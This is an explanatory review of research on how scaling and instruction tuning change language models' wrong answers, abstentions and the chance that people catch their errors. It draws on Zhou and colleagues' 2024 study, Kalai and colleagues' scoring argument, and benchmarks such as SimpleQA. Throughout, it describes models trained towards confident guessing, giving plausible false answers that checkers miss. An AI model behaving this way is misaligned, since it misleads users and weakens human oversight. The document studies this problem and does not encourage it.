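# How language model errors and their detectability change with scale and instruction tuning

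## How wrong answers, abstentions and missed errors are counted

Large language models learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to respond to questions and requests. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. The models' replies are often right, but the wrong ones tend to be fluent and may include a precise date or a believable book title. Researchers call a plausible statement that is false or unsupported a hallucination. A model can also abstain by declining to answer or replying "I don't know".

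Larger and more heavily tuned models get more questions right. Researchers disagree about whether these models also answer more of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining, and whether readers can still recognize the wrong answers. The disagreement is partly factual and partly arithmetic, since the error rate calculated from the same set of replies can rise or fall depending on the denominator.

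### How training changes the reply to a question the model cannot answer

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The result is a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns what is true only where the truth follows a pattern. Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but they can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. If the date never occurs in the training text, the base model still has to continue the words "was born on", and nearly all the natural continuations are wrong dates. In the research paper behind OpenAI's post, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a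 well-trained base model would make errors of this kind even if its training text contained no mistakes.

Scaling a language model, which means training it with more parameters, data and computation, lets it recall more facts. It also seems to change what the model outputs when it lacks the answer. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving base models of different sizes the opening of a numbered list to complete. One list was supposed to name 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The smaller models ran out of facts and repeated themselves, while the larger ones produced more correct items but also more invented ones. In lists about people who do not exist, where every item was necessarily wrong, invented items rose from about 15% of the output in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

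These were small models by current standards, and a list with 25 numbered slots pushes any model to keep going, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. The direction of the change matters more, because anyone can see that a list repeating "blue" nine times has failed, but readers may mistake an invented title by an invented artist for a real answer.

Instruction tuning is further training, using written examples or human feedback, that makes a base model answer requests. Without it, a base model given a question may simply continue the text without answering. Ivgi and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions of their models, on average, repeated themselves less and invented more. The tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was an exception because it often stopped early or changed the subject, and so gave fewer items of every kind. The effects of tuning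 depend heavily on the examples used. Developers can teach a model to abstain by including questions answered with "I don't know", but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that this behavior carries over poorly to new subjects and that later fine-tuning can erode it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers, and the developer trains a second program (the reward model) to predict which answers they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and the reward model learns that preference. This would make the language model less likely to abstain. But Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy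 theories and common misconceptions, so its effects are not all harmful.

Reasoning models go through a further training stage, usually reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. They learn to write out intermediate steps before answering. If only right answers are rewarded, this stage does not encourage a model to answer "this cannot be determined". *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested one openly published model after successive stages of tuning. Tuning as a whole raised both accuracy and abstention, except on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail. The stage with checkable rewards, however, lowered abstention.

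The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from tuning and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. Reinforcement learning can also train models to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing. It improved at this, while the larger general-purpose models in the same comparison were not consistently better than smaller ones.

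### Sorting the responses

The simplest way to count responses is to sort them into three categories, correct, abstaining and wrong. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions graded this way. In one example, the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong, and "I don't know the answer to that question" counts as not attempted.

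Studies differ in how they separate wrong answers from abstentions. SimpleQA marks a response wrong if it names the correct scorer, Weghorst, but adds, with stated doubt, that van Dijk scored too, because the addition contradicts the reference answer even when hedged. Kirichenko and colleagues count as abstention any response that refrains from answering directly, including by communicating uncertainty or caveats, so some heavily hedged replies could fall under abstention rather than error. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) uses a wider category, avoidance, which also includes outputs that are not answers at all. A fall in avoidance can therefore mean that a model declines less often, or only that it produces less gibberish.

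### The rates, with an invented example

A model answers *c* questions correctly, abstains on *a* questions and answers *w* questions wrongly, so the total number of questions is *c* + *a* + *w*. A person or a program then checks the answers and accepts *u* of the wrong ones as right.

The wrong-answer rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The error rate among attempted questions leaves abstentions out of the denominator; Wei and colleagues report its complement, "correct given attempted". The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions on which the model either abstained or answered wrongly. It shows how readily a model answers when it would have done better to abstain. The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker lets through, so it depends on both the checker and the model. The undetected-error rate is the wrong-answer rate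 multiplied by the miss rate, and it is the rate that should concern anyone who acts on the answers.

The three models in this table are invented, and so are all their figures. Each model answers the same 100 questions.

| | Formula | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | c | 40 | 70 | 90 |
| Abstentions | a | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong | w | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Wrong-answer rate | w / (c + a + w) | 10% | 25% | 5% |
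| Error rate among attempted questions | w / (c + w) | 20% | 26% | 5% |
| Guessing rate | w / (a + w) | 17% | 83% | 50% |
| Miss rate | u / w | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Undetected errors | u | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Undetected-error rate | u / (c + a + w) | 2% | 10% | 3% |

Model B is far more accurate than model A, but it also gives two and a half times as many wrong answers. Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions must add up to 100, so when abstentions fall by 45 and correct answers rise by only 30, wrong answers must rise by 15. In general, wrong answers increase whenever abstentions fall by more than correct answers rise.

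Real models have done the same. On SimpleQA in 2024, Wei and colleagues recorded 5.1% correct and 19.6% wrong for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of three models that the developer Anthropic released together. Claude 3 Opus, the largest, had 23.5% correct and 36.9% wrong. By the error rate among attempted questions the larger model was better, at about 61% against 79%. By the guessing rate it was worse, at about 48% against 21%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller sibling GPT-4o-mini left only about 1% of questions unattempted, so nearly every extra correct answer came out of the wrong ones, and the larger model's wrong-answer rate was 60.8% against 90.5%. A model that never abstains has no abstentions to lose. (Wei and colleagues kept only questions that at least one OpenAI model had got wrong, so all of these rates are much higher than everyday use would produce.)

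Model C shows what happens once a checker enters the picture. Compared with B, it gives one fifth as many wrong answers, while the miss rate grows by half, from 40% to 60%. Undetected errors fall from 10 to 3. Compared with A, C gives half as many wrong answers but the miss rate has tripled, and undetected errors rise from 2 to 3, even though C is more than twice as accurate. For an earlier model 1 and a later model 2, with miss rates m₁ and m₂, undetected errors fall only if

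w₁ / w₂ > m₂ / m₁,

that is, only if wrong answers shrink by a larger factor than the miss rate grows. Between A and C the break-even point is a miss rate of 40%. If checkers missed less than that on C's errors, C would beat A on this count as well.

C also gives far more correct answers than A. If the checker accepts every correct answer, a user of A gets 42 accepted answers, of which 2 are false (4.8%), and a user of C gets 93, of which 3 are false (3.2%). Which comparison matters depends on what happens to the questions A declines. A's abstentions are quite useful if a person then looks up the answers properly, but C looks better if nobody does.

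### Two studies, one phrase

"Hallucination rate" has no standard denominator. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses the term for two different quantities. The first is the share of individual factual claims that contain an error, measured with web browsing on and with prompts like those ChatGPT users send. This rate was 65% lower for the reasoning version of GPT-5 than for its predecessor, o3. The second comes from SimpleQA without web access and appears to be a share of all questions asked. It was 0.40 for GPT-5 and 0.46 for o3, a reduction of about 13%. OpenAI also reports the share of responses with at least one major factual error, which fell by 78%. A reply with forty claims, one of them seriously false, adds very little to the claim-level rate but counts in full at the response level. These figures are compatible, but a reader who saw only one would get quite a different idea of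 how much had changed.

A third usage, close to the guessing rate, comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct ones. An article on the DeepLearning.AI site, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, wrongly described the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which cannot both be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100%. With the benchmark's own denominator, the 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model did not get fully right. The model therefore answered about 40% of all questions wrongly, less than half the share that the article's wording implies.

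Studies also differ in what they count as an error. Kalai and colleagues count plausible falsehoods as hallucinations, but note that another common definition covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt, which could include a lucky guess. Instructions also affect the counts. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to answer only if it is confident, which should produce more abstentions than asking the question alone.

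The grader, usually another language model, is another source of error. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two, though they estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. Longer replies are harder to grade. Human reviewers agreed with OpenAI's claim-level grader only 75% of the time, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, the results suggested that the grader had found more of the real errors than the reviewers had. Differences of a point or two between models probably mean little under any of these measures.

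### The disagreement

Zhou and colleagues argue that scaling and tuning, as developers practised them up to GPT-4, made models less reliable. They say that models came to give sensible-looking wrong answers where they had previously avoided answering, and that people checking the answers often missed the errors. OpenAI and Kalai and colleagues accept that models guess, and say they continue to do so because of how they are scored. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for an abstention, so training a model for a high score teaches it to guess. If they are right, changing the scoring would correct much of the guessing.

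*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews explanations of hallucination, including a more pessimistic one based on a 2024 proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI replies that a model can abstain when it is uncertain, so hallucination is not inevitable even though perfect accuracy is impossible.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may reflect developers' pursuit of high benchmark scores and a diligent manner, which brings their position closer to OpenAI's than the papers' titles suggest. Much of the remaining disagreement is empirical. It concerns whether wrong answers have become less common in newer models, including those with reasoning training, and whether a tuned model still carries a usable signal of what it does not know. It also concerns whether people and automated checks catch enough of the remaining errors for a lower wrong-answer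 rate to mean fewer undetected ones.

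## The case that scaling and tuning made models less reliable

Before chatbots came into wide use, researchers found that larger models gave more false answers. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, replied "You smash a mirror." The largest, with 175 billion, replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

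Lin and colleagues call the second kind of reply an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that the training text makes likely. They contrast it with a failed multiplication, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for 1241 times 123 (the right answer is 152,643). Errors like that should become rarer as a model learns its training text better, but imitative falsehoods should become more common, because the model also gets better at reproducing human superstitions.

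The results fit this reasoning. In GPT-Neo/J, an openly published family similar to GPT-3, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best-scoring model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who had internet access and a suggested two minutes per question.

An answer counts as truthful here if it asserts nothing false, so even "No comment" passes. The best model gave true and informative answers to only 21% of the questions, and true but uninformative answers to another 37%. Small models probably owed some of their advantage to uninformative answers, since Lin and colleagues found that larger models were more informative. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a vague reply is impossible (though no model did significantly better than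 chance). When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, truthfulness rose with size. The decline in truthfulness with size therefore applies to questions about popular errors and is little evidence about questions in general.

The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions also introduced a bias. They tested some of them on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437 of the final 817. That would make the largest GPT-3 look worse than the smaller GPT-3 models, but it wouldn't explain the similar trend in GPT-Neo/J, which wasn't used for filtering.

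Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to help more than scaling alone, and models released soon after the benchmark did score better, although they remained well below the human score. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports error rates between 4% and 35% for its original models across four tasks, one of which was TruthfulQA. Even 35% is lower than the 42% of false answers from the best model of 2021, though the later experiment used a sample of 500 questions and a language model as grader. After the models were tuned to sound warmer, their error rate on TruthfulQA rose by 8.4 percentage points. Tuning can evidently raise or lower truthfulness, depending on what the developer is tuning for.

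### Thirty-two models and five ordinary tasks

Zhou and colleagues made a broader claim in 2024, using tasks that do not depend on popular misconceptions. They call a model reliable if its errors follow a pattern that people can understand and allow for. A model can therefore become more accurate but less reliable. Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models can add 50-digit numbers, so people trust them with arithmetic, but one of them still gets "Add 3913 and 92" wrong.

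Zhou and colleagues gave five sets of questions to 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve models from BLOOM, an open research project. Seventeen were base models and fifteen had some form of tuning. The oldest GPT model was GPT-3 ada, from 2020, and the newest was the June 2023 build of GPT-4.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | What difficulty depends on | Example, with its difficulty |
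|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35) |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters | "ngiotuq" (50) |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the starting city is | Within 27 km of Toronto (92) |
| Science | Multiple-choice questions, basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human judgements of difficulty | What light shining through a diamond can do (37) |
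| Transforms | Extract, reformat or rearrange information | 730 | Length of text and amount of change | Give the domain of an email address (39) |

The researchers gave each model every question in 15 phrasings, which were drawn from or inspired by textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet. They then used simple text-matching rules to sort the roughly 4.2 million responses into correct, avoidant and incorrect.

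The difficulty figures come from the first of two human studies, an online survey in which participants answered benchmark questions and said how likely they thought success was. For each benchmark, the researchers looked for a measurable feature that matched those expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 35 means people expect the average person to fail about 35% of the time. Most participants were not experts, which explains why a question about cities near Toronto scores 92. Zhou and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences on this scale.

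### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

In all three families, larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers and fewer avoidant ones. In the GPT family, avoidance fell sharply between GPT-3 ada and text-davinci-003, a tuned model from 2022. It rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo, the next release, and almost disappeared in GPT-4. Correct answers replaced only some of the avoidant ones, and wrong answers replaced the rest. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less. "They are answering almost everything these days," José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, told *Nature*, as quoted by Engadget.

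Avoidance fell, and Zhou and colleagues found little sign that the remaining abstentions were concentrated on the hardest questions, where they are most useful. Wrong answers became more frequent as difficulty rose, while avoidance mostly stayed level or rose only briefly. The exceptions were a few weak correlations between avoidance and difficulty, including those for the last three GPT models on anagrams, cities and science. On the hard science questions, models did about as well as random guessing, according to Hayadan's *Chatbots are evolving, becoming more sophisticated*. With four options per question, a model that knows none of the answers but never abstains gets about a quarter of them right.

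GPT-3 ada and GPT-4 differ in both size and tuning, so comparing them can't show whether size or tuning caused the change. BLOOM and LLaMA allow a cleaner test because nine of their base models have a tuned counterpart with the same number of parameters and the same pretraining. Tuning the largest BLOOM model added only about 2% to its training computation, so scale can hardly explain a difference between the base and tuned versions. This comparison isn't perfect, since Zhou and colleagues ran the tuned version in a compressed form to fit their hardware. They plotted avoidance and wrong answers against training computation, with separate trends for base and tuned models.

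The tuned models avoided answering much less often and gave many more wrong answers than base models of similar scale. As computation increased, wrong answers rose considerably among base models and did not fall among tuned models, even though the tuned models also gave more correct answers. The guessing rate, which is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, rose in both groups. Zhou and colleagues call a high guessing rate "ultracrepidarian", an old word for giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about.

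The tuned BLOOM models learned from examples of many tasks, without human feedback, while the tuned LLaMA models went through RLHF and safety training. The trend lines pool both groups, so they don't show which kind of tuning reduces avoidance more.

If wrong answers stay level while correct answers rise, someone who uses only the answers a model gives is still better off with the larger tuned model. The evidence against scaling tuned models is therefore that it did not reduce wrong answers, which is a weaker criticism than the paper's title might suggest.

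The comparison with base models has a more serious weakness. Most of their avoidant responses were output that couldn't be interpreted as an answer, rather than abstentions. Zhou and colleagues count both correct and avoidant responses towards "prudence", so a program that printed random letters would score 100%.

Some of the drop in avoidance was therefore an improvement. A tuned model that recognizes a question and attempts it is more useful than a base model that does neither, even if some of the attempts fail. Similarly, some of the extra wrong answers from larger base models may come simply from being able to give an answer at all. Zhou and colleagues also report that more of the tuned models' remaining avoidance consisted of explicit statements of not knowing the answer, but they add that this improvement was inconsistent and far too small to make up for the overall drop.

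But the objection doesn't remove the problem for users, who may act on a plausible wrong answer but wouldn't have acted on gibberish. I think base models were safe on these questions by accident, and that tuning removed this protection without teaching the models to decline to answer instead.

### Difficulty concordance

Users could tolerate many errors if they knew where to expect them. Zhou and colleagues measure how closely a model's errors track question difficulty, which they call difficulty concordance. Suppose two models each answer half of 100 questions correctly. The first gets the 50 easiest right and the 50 hardest wrong. The second gets 70% of the easier half right and 30% of the harder half. Both do better on easy questions, but only the first has a difficulty cutoff below which users can trust its answers.

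The measure is how sharply success drops as questions get harder. For a smooth S-shaped decline, it equals the steepest slope, *x*, which the researchers convert to a score between 0 and 100 using 100 × *x* / (*x* + 1). A slope of 1 gives 50, a slope of 4 gives 80, and the sudden drop of the first invented model gives 100. Correlation, by contrast, can be high even for a model that makes mistakes at every level of difficulty.

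Human difficulty predicted the models' success quite well in almost every case, so people's intuitions about hard questions have some use, but the models still made mistakes on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty level of any benchmark, once the researchers had discounted lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones except in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* recounts that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in 2022 that the mismatch between human and machine difficulty might diminish over time. Zhou and colleagues found no such improvement from scaling or tuning, and tuned models had lower concordance for correct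 answers than base models did.

That last comparison needs care because a model that can do only the easiest sums is highly predictable, and it may lose concordance as soon as it starts to solve some harder ones. Few users would want the weaker model back for that reason. The persistence of errors on easy questions is better evidence for the paper's claim, because it doesn't depend on counting general failure in a model's favor.

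Research from 2026 suggests that models can still fail on easy questions. *The Unreasonable Benchmark* (Wang, 2026) argues that the hardest tests reveal little about routine use, and that simple questions frequently expose persistent weaknesses. In an experiment with a graduate economics exam, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that adding a red herring to the problems lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. The drop was largest on problems that the models themselves had rated as easy. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their accuracy.

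A model that judges difficulty this poorly would have trouble abstaining on the right questions, which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that avoidance stayed flat as difficulty increased. However, the ratings came from asking each model to rate difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving the problem, and there are other ways to measure a model's uncertainty.

### The same question in other words

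Errors are also hard to anticipate if they depend on the phrasing. Zhou and colleagues define prompting stability as the chance that a response stays in the same category when the wording changes. For questions that a model answered correctly in one phrasing, they measure how often it also answers correctly in another phrasing chosen at random from the 15. They also measure how often responses that were not correct stay that way, then average the two probabilities and rescale the result to run from 0 to 100. They compute a second version based on whether a response stays wrong or stays free of error.

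The newer models were less sensitive to how a prompt was worded. Base GPT models and all the LLaMA models were very sensitive to wording, even on sums, where it should hardly matter. Some base models could solve easy problems only when the researchers happened to find a suitable phrasing. Tuning made the models more stable on average, but pockets of variability remained at every level of difficulty. Some phrasings also worked unusually well on hard questions but produced more errors on easy ones, so a user who chose a phrasing after a few successes on hard questions would get worse answers to everyday ones.

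This finding doesn't fit the paper's title well, because stability is one of the paper's measures of reliability and it improved with both scaling and tuning. More recent results are consistent with the finding, at least for the strongest models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score based on ten closely related versions of each prompt. On instructions about the number of words in a reply, GPT-5 scored 96% on the ordinary measure and 88% on the stricter one. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, dropped from 83.1% to 40% on the same instructions, and from 69.2% to 12% on another type. These tests measure instruction-following, not factual accuracy, so they don't show whether GPT-5's factual answers are equally stable. They do show that ordinary accuracy can hide a lot of instability, and that the amount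 varies greatly between models of the same period.

The wording of the prompts may also have affected how often models abstained. Some prompts in the transforms benchmark told the model to produce only the requested output, and one of the science prompts said that it needed to provide the correct option. The researchers used no system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or company can add before a user's question. This setup gave models little encouragement to express doubt, though they might have done so in an ordinary conversation. The choice is defensible because people do write prompts like these, but the avoidance rates may be lower than they would be if the prompts asked models to abstain when unsure.

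### What people accepted as correct

Wrong answers do less harm if people notice them. In the second human study, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the models' outputs and asked them to mark each one as correct, avoidant, incorrect or "unsure". They recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for paid studies, and paid them £9 an hour. Most participants were again non-experts.

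The most serious mistake people can make when checking a model's answers is to accept a wrong one as correct. If people were good supervisors, there would be a range of easy questions on which models seldom erred and people caught most of the errors. The researchers found such a range only for easy sums and for anagrams, where it extended to somewhat harder questions. On the other tasks, people accepted too many wrong answers at every level of difficulty for the researchers to consider any range safe.

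Both exceptions are tasks where checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Anyone can compare the letters of a proposed word with the anagram's, or redo a short sum on paper. Checking which city is the largest within 98 kilometres of Altea, in Spain, requires a map and population figures. Checking the answer to a graduate chemistry question requires training that most participants did not have, and checking a rearranged conference timetable requires patience.

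People could recognize harder questions, but they did not reject answers to them more often than answers to easier ones. The Universitat Politècnica de València notes that they were free to answer "I'm not sure" and interprets their behavior as overconfidence.

Futurism, a technology news site, reported that between 10% and 40% of all judgements about accuracy were wrong. This range gives a rough indication of the miss rate, but the wrong judgements could include cases where participants rejected correct answers.

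The study supports the claim that non-experts are bad at checking plausible answers in fields they don't know. It gives less support to the idea that people became worse at checking as models improved, because the published curves show results by question difficulty, not by model size or age. GPT-4's errors may have been harder to spot than GPT-3's, since more of GPT-3's failures were obviously not answers, but the curves don't isolate that comparison. Doctors or chemists checking work in their own field might also do much better than these participants. But many people use chatbots for subjects in which they aren't experts, so testing non-experts is closer to ordinary use than it may seem.

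### Objections and later models

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia called Zhou and colleagues' paper well done but objected to some of the tasks. He said that anagrams, long sums and distances between cities are particularly hard for language models, and doubted that many people use the models for them. These tasks are hard partly because language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters or digits, not as individual characters. The objection applies less to the science and transforms benchmarks, where Zhou and colleagues also found errors at low difficulty (except for GPT-4 in science).

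The age of the models is a larger problem. *Nature* received the paper in June 2023 and published it in September 2024, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid thought the conclusions would probably extend to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which use a similar technical approach, but not to o1. When he tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview by hand, he saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they included no models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and that such models may behave differently.

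Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also tried some newer models informally. An online document that accompanies the paper gives dozens of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. o1-preview correctly unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but for "myyum" it answered "mummy", which needs a third m, instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest problems, o1-preview and o1-mini ran for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The document also contains pairs of prompts that ask the same question in different words, where the model answered one correctly and the other incorrectly.

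Haya's impression is compatible with these examples, because a model can make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 and still make some on easy questions. The researchers call their examples anecdotal, and they took the ones meant to show a lack of avoidance from the hardest 1% of tasks. Such examples show that a failure can occur but not how often, and the original argument was about frequency. The paper's conclusions are therefore well supported for the models of 2020 to 2023 and remain a hypothesis for later ones.

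Some of the same researchers have since worked on predicting errors. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) replaced the single difficulty score with 18 scales. These measure how much a question relies on, for example, logical reasoning, knowledge of a particular field, or the ability to work out what another person believes. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and the researchers compared the ratings with the performance of 15 models.

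The method gives each model an ability level on each scale. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail, because it has only 2 on the second scale, where the question requires 4. A separate program trained on such ratings can estimate the chance of success on a new question. It predicted success better than the standard methods it was compared with, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data.

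This changes the earlier argument somewhat, because if a program can predict many errors from the demands of a question, they are less erratic than they look on a single scale of human difficulty. A five-letter anagram may be easy for a person but require something a model does poorly. The 2025 study also found that size mostly determined how much the models knew, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, mathematics, abstraction and understanding other people's minds. "Larger" and "more heavily tuned" therefore cover changes with quite different effects. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues still describe current systems as highly unreliable and unpredictable. Ordinary users don't have the 18 ratings, so the practical benefit depends on someone building the predictor into a product, where it could send a question to a better model or stop an answer that is likely to be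 wrong.

### What the developers were aiming for

Zhou and colleagues suggest how developers' aims could have produced these results, though they don't claim that scaling and tuning must lead to them. Larger training sets tend to include more difficult examples and give more weight to authoritative sources, which could improve performance on hard questions without helping much on easy ones. Benchmarks reward a higher total of correct answers, however difficult the questions are. Tuning had usually penalized answers that hedged or looked uncertain. The researchers cite a 2022 Anthropic paper whose aim was a model that is "never evasive", and they regard that aim as an incentive for reckless answers.

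This explanation is in some tension with the paper's strongest statements. If models became less reliable because of what developers rewarded, a developer who rewarded abstention could scale and tune a model without the same loss. The remedies that Zhou and colleagues suggest are based on that assumption. They propose collecting many more human judgements of how hard questions are and whether answers are right, and using them in training. A model would then be penalised for failing at questions that people find easy, and for giving wrong answers that people tend to accept. For medicine and other critical fields, they suggest models that can decline to answer, or a second AI system that checks the first. Human difficulty ratings could be especially useful where RLHF has weakened a model's own confidence signal.

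*How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes work on one such remedy. A program estimates how likely the model's answer is to be right and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the estimate falls below a threshold, such as 80%. Raising the threshold removes more wrong answers but also some correct ones. Earlier work of this kind mostly tried to improve the average over all questions. Moros-Daval, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, also wants to account for difficulty, so that on simple questions a user gets either a correct answer or an admission of ignorance. That would restore the safe range that the 2024 study looked for and rarely found, provided that the confidence estimates are good enough.

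## The case that guessing comes from how models are scored

Zhou and colleagues suspected that developers had encouraged reckless answers through what they chose to reward. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues turned a similar suspicion into a formal argument. One half covers the errors of base models, and the other explains why later training tends to teach a model to guess when it could teach it to abstain.

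In April 2026 *Nature* published "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations", which *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) cites under the same first three authors as the 2025 preprint. It is very probably a later version of that preprint, because it makes the same case against accuracy scores and proposes the same remedy. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the *Nature* paper also includes an experiment on four frontier models that the preprint lacks.

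### Why a base model produces false statements

Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Their Is-It-Valid task is to tell which are which in a mix of statements, half from the training text and half picked at random from E.

Any base model can do this sorting, well or badly, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

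err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the share of false statements in the model's output, err_IIV is the share of the pile that the rule sorts wrongly, and δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the pile with the model's output. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile. If the rule accepts an error, the model must give it a probability above 1/|E|, so it is more than twice as common in the output as in the pile. The rule can also reject valid statements, which happens when the training text contains statements to which the model gives a low probability. A calibrated model produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the text. But there are few valid statements, and each of the low-probability ones contributes only a tiny share of the output, so most of the low-probability output must be false.

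The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all accepted statements and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to close this gap, because if the two differed, multiplying all those probabilities by the same number could improve the model's predictions. Kalai and colleagues point to OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

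### The floor set by facts seen once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the proof links a base model's minimum error rate to how many facts appear only once in its training data. Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

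The singletons are used to estimate how many facts are missing from the data altogether, with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once is more likely to find new ones than someone who has seen every species on their list dozens of times. The model may still get the singletons themselves right, since it may have memorized them.

In full, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

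err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday). The third term can be large. With a million examples it is almost 12 percentage points, which on its own reduces a floor of 20% to about 8%. With ten billion it is below 0.2 points.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate comes close to the floor. It memorizes every answer in the data. On the remaining questions, it abstains as often as writers do in the training text and otherwise guesses at random. These abstentions help little because they reflect what the writers didn't know. A base model copies how often writers admit not knowing a date, whether or not it has learned the date itself.

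The theorem applies to any method of learning from the same examples, so extra parameters cannot lower the floor. More text may lower it if the text repeats rare facts, but not if it mostly adds new ones. The theorem doesn't imply that larger models should make more errors, so it doesn't explain the increase in wrong answers that Zhou and colleagues found among larger base models.

The result depends on several assumptions:

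- The training text contains only valid statements. Kalai and colleagues expect real text, which has errors, to produce higher error rates.
- Users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the training data. They call this unrealistic, and again expect more errors where it fails.
- Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and there is only one way to write it.
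- Wrong answers greatly outnumber valid ones, and the model is close to calibrated.

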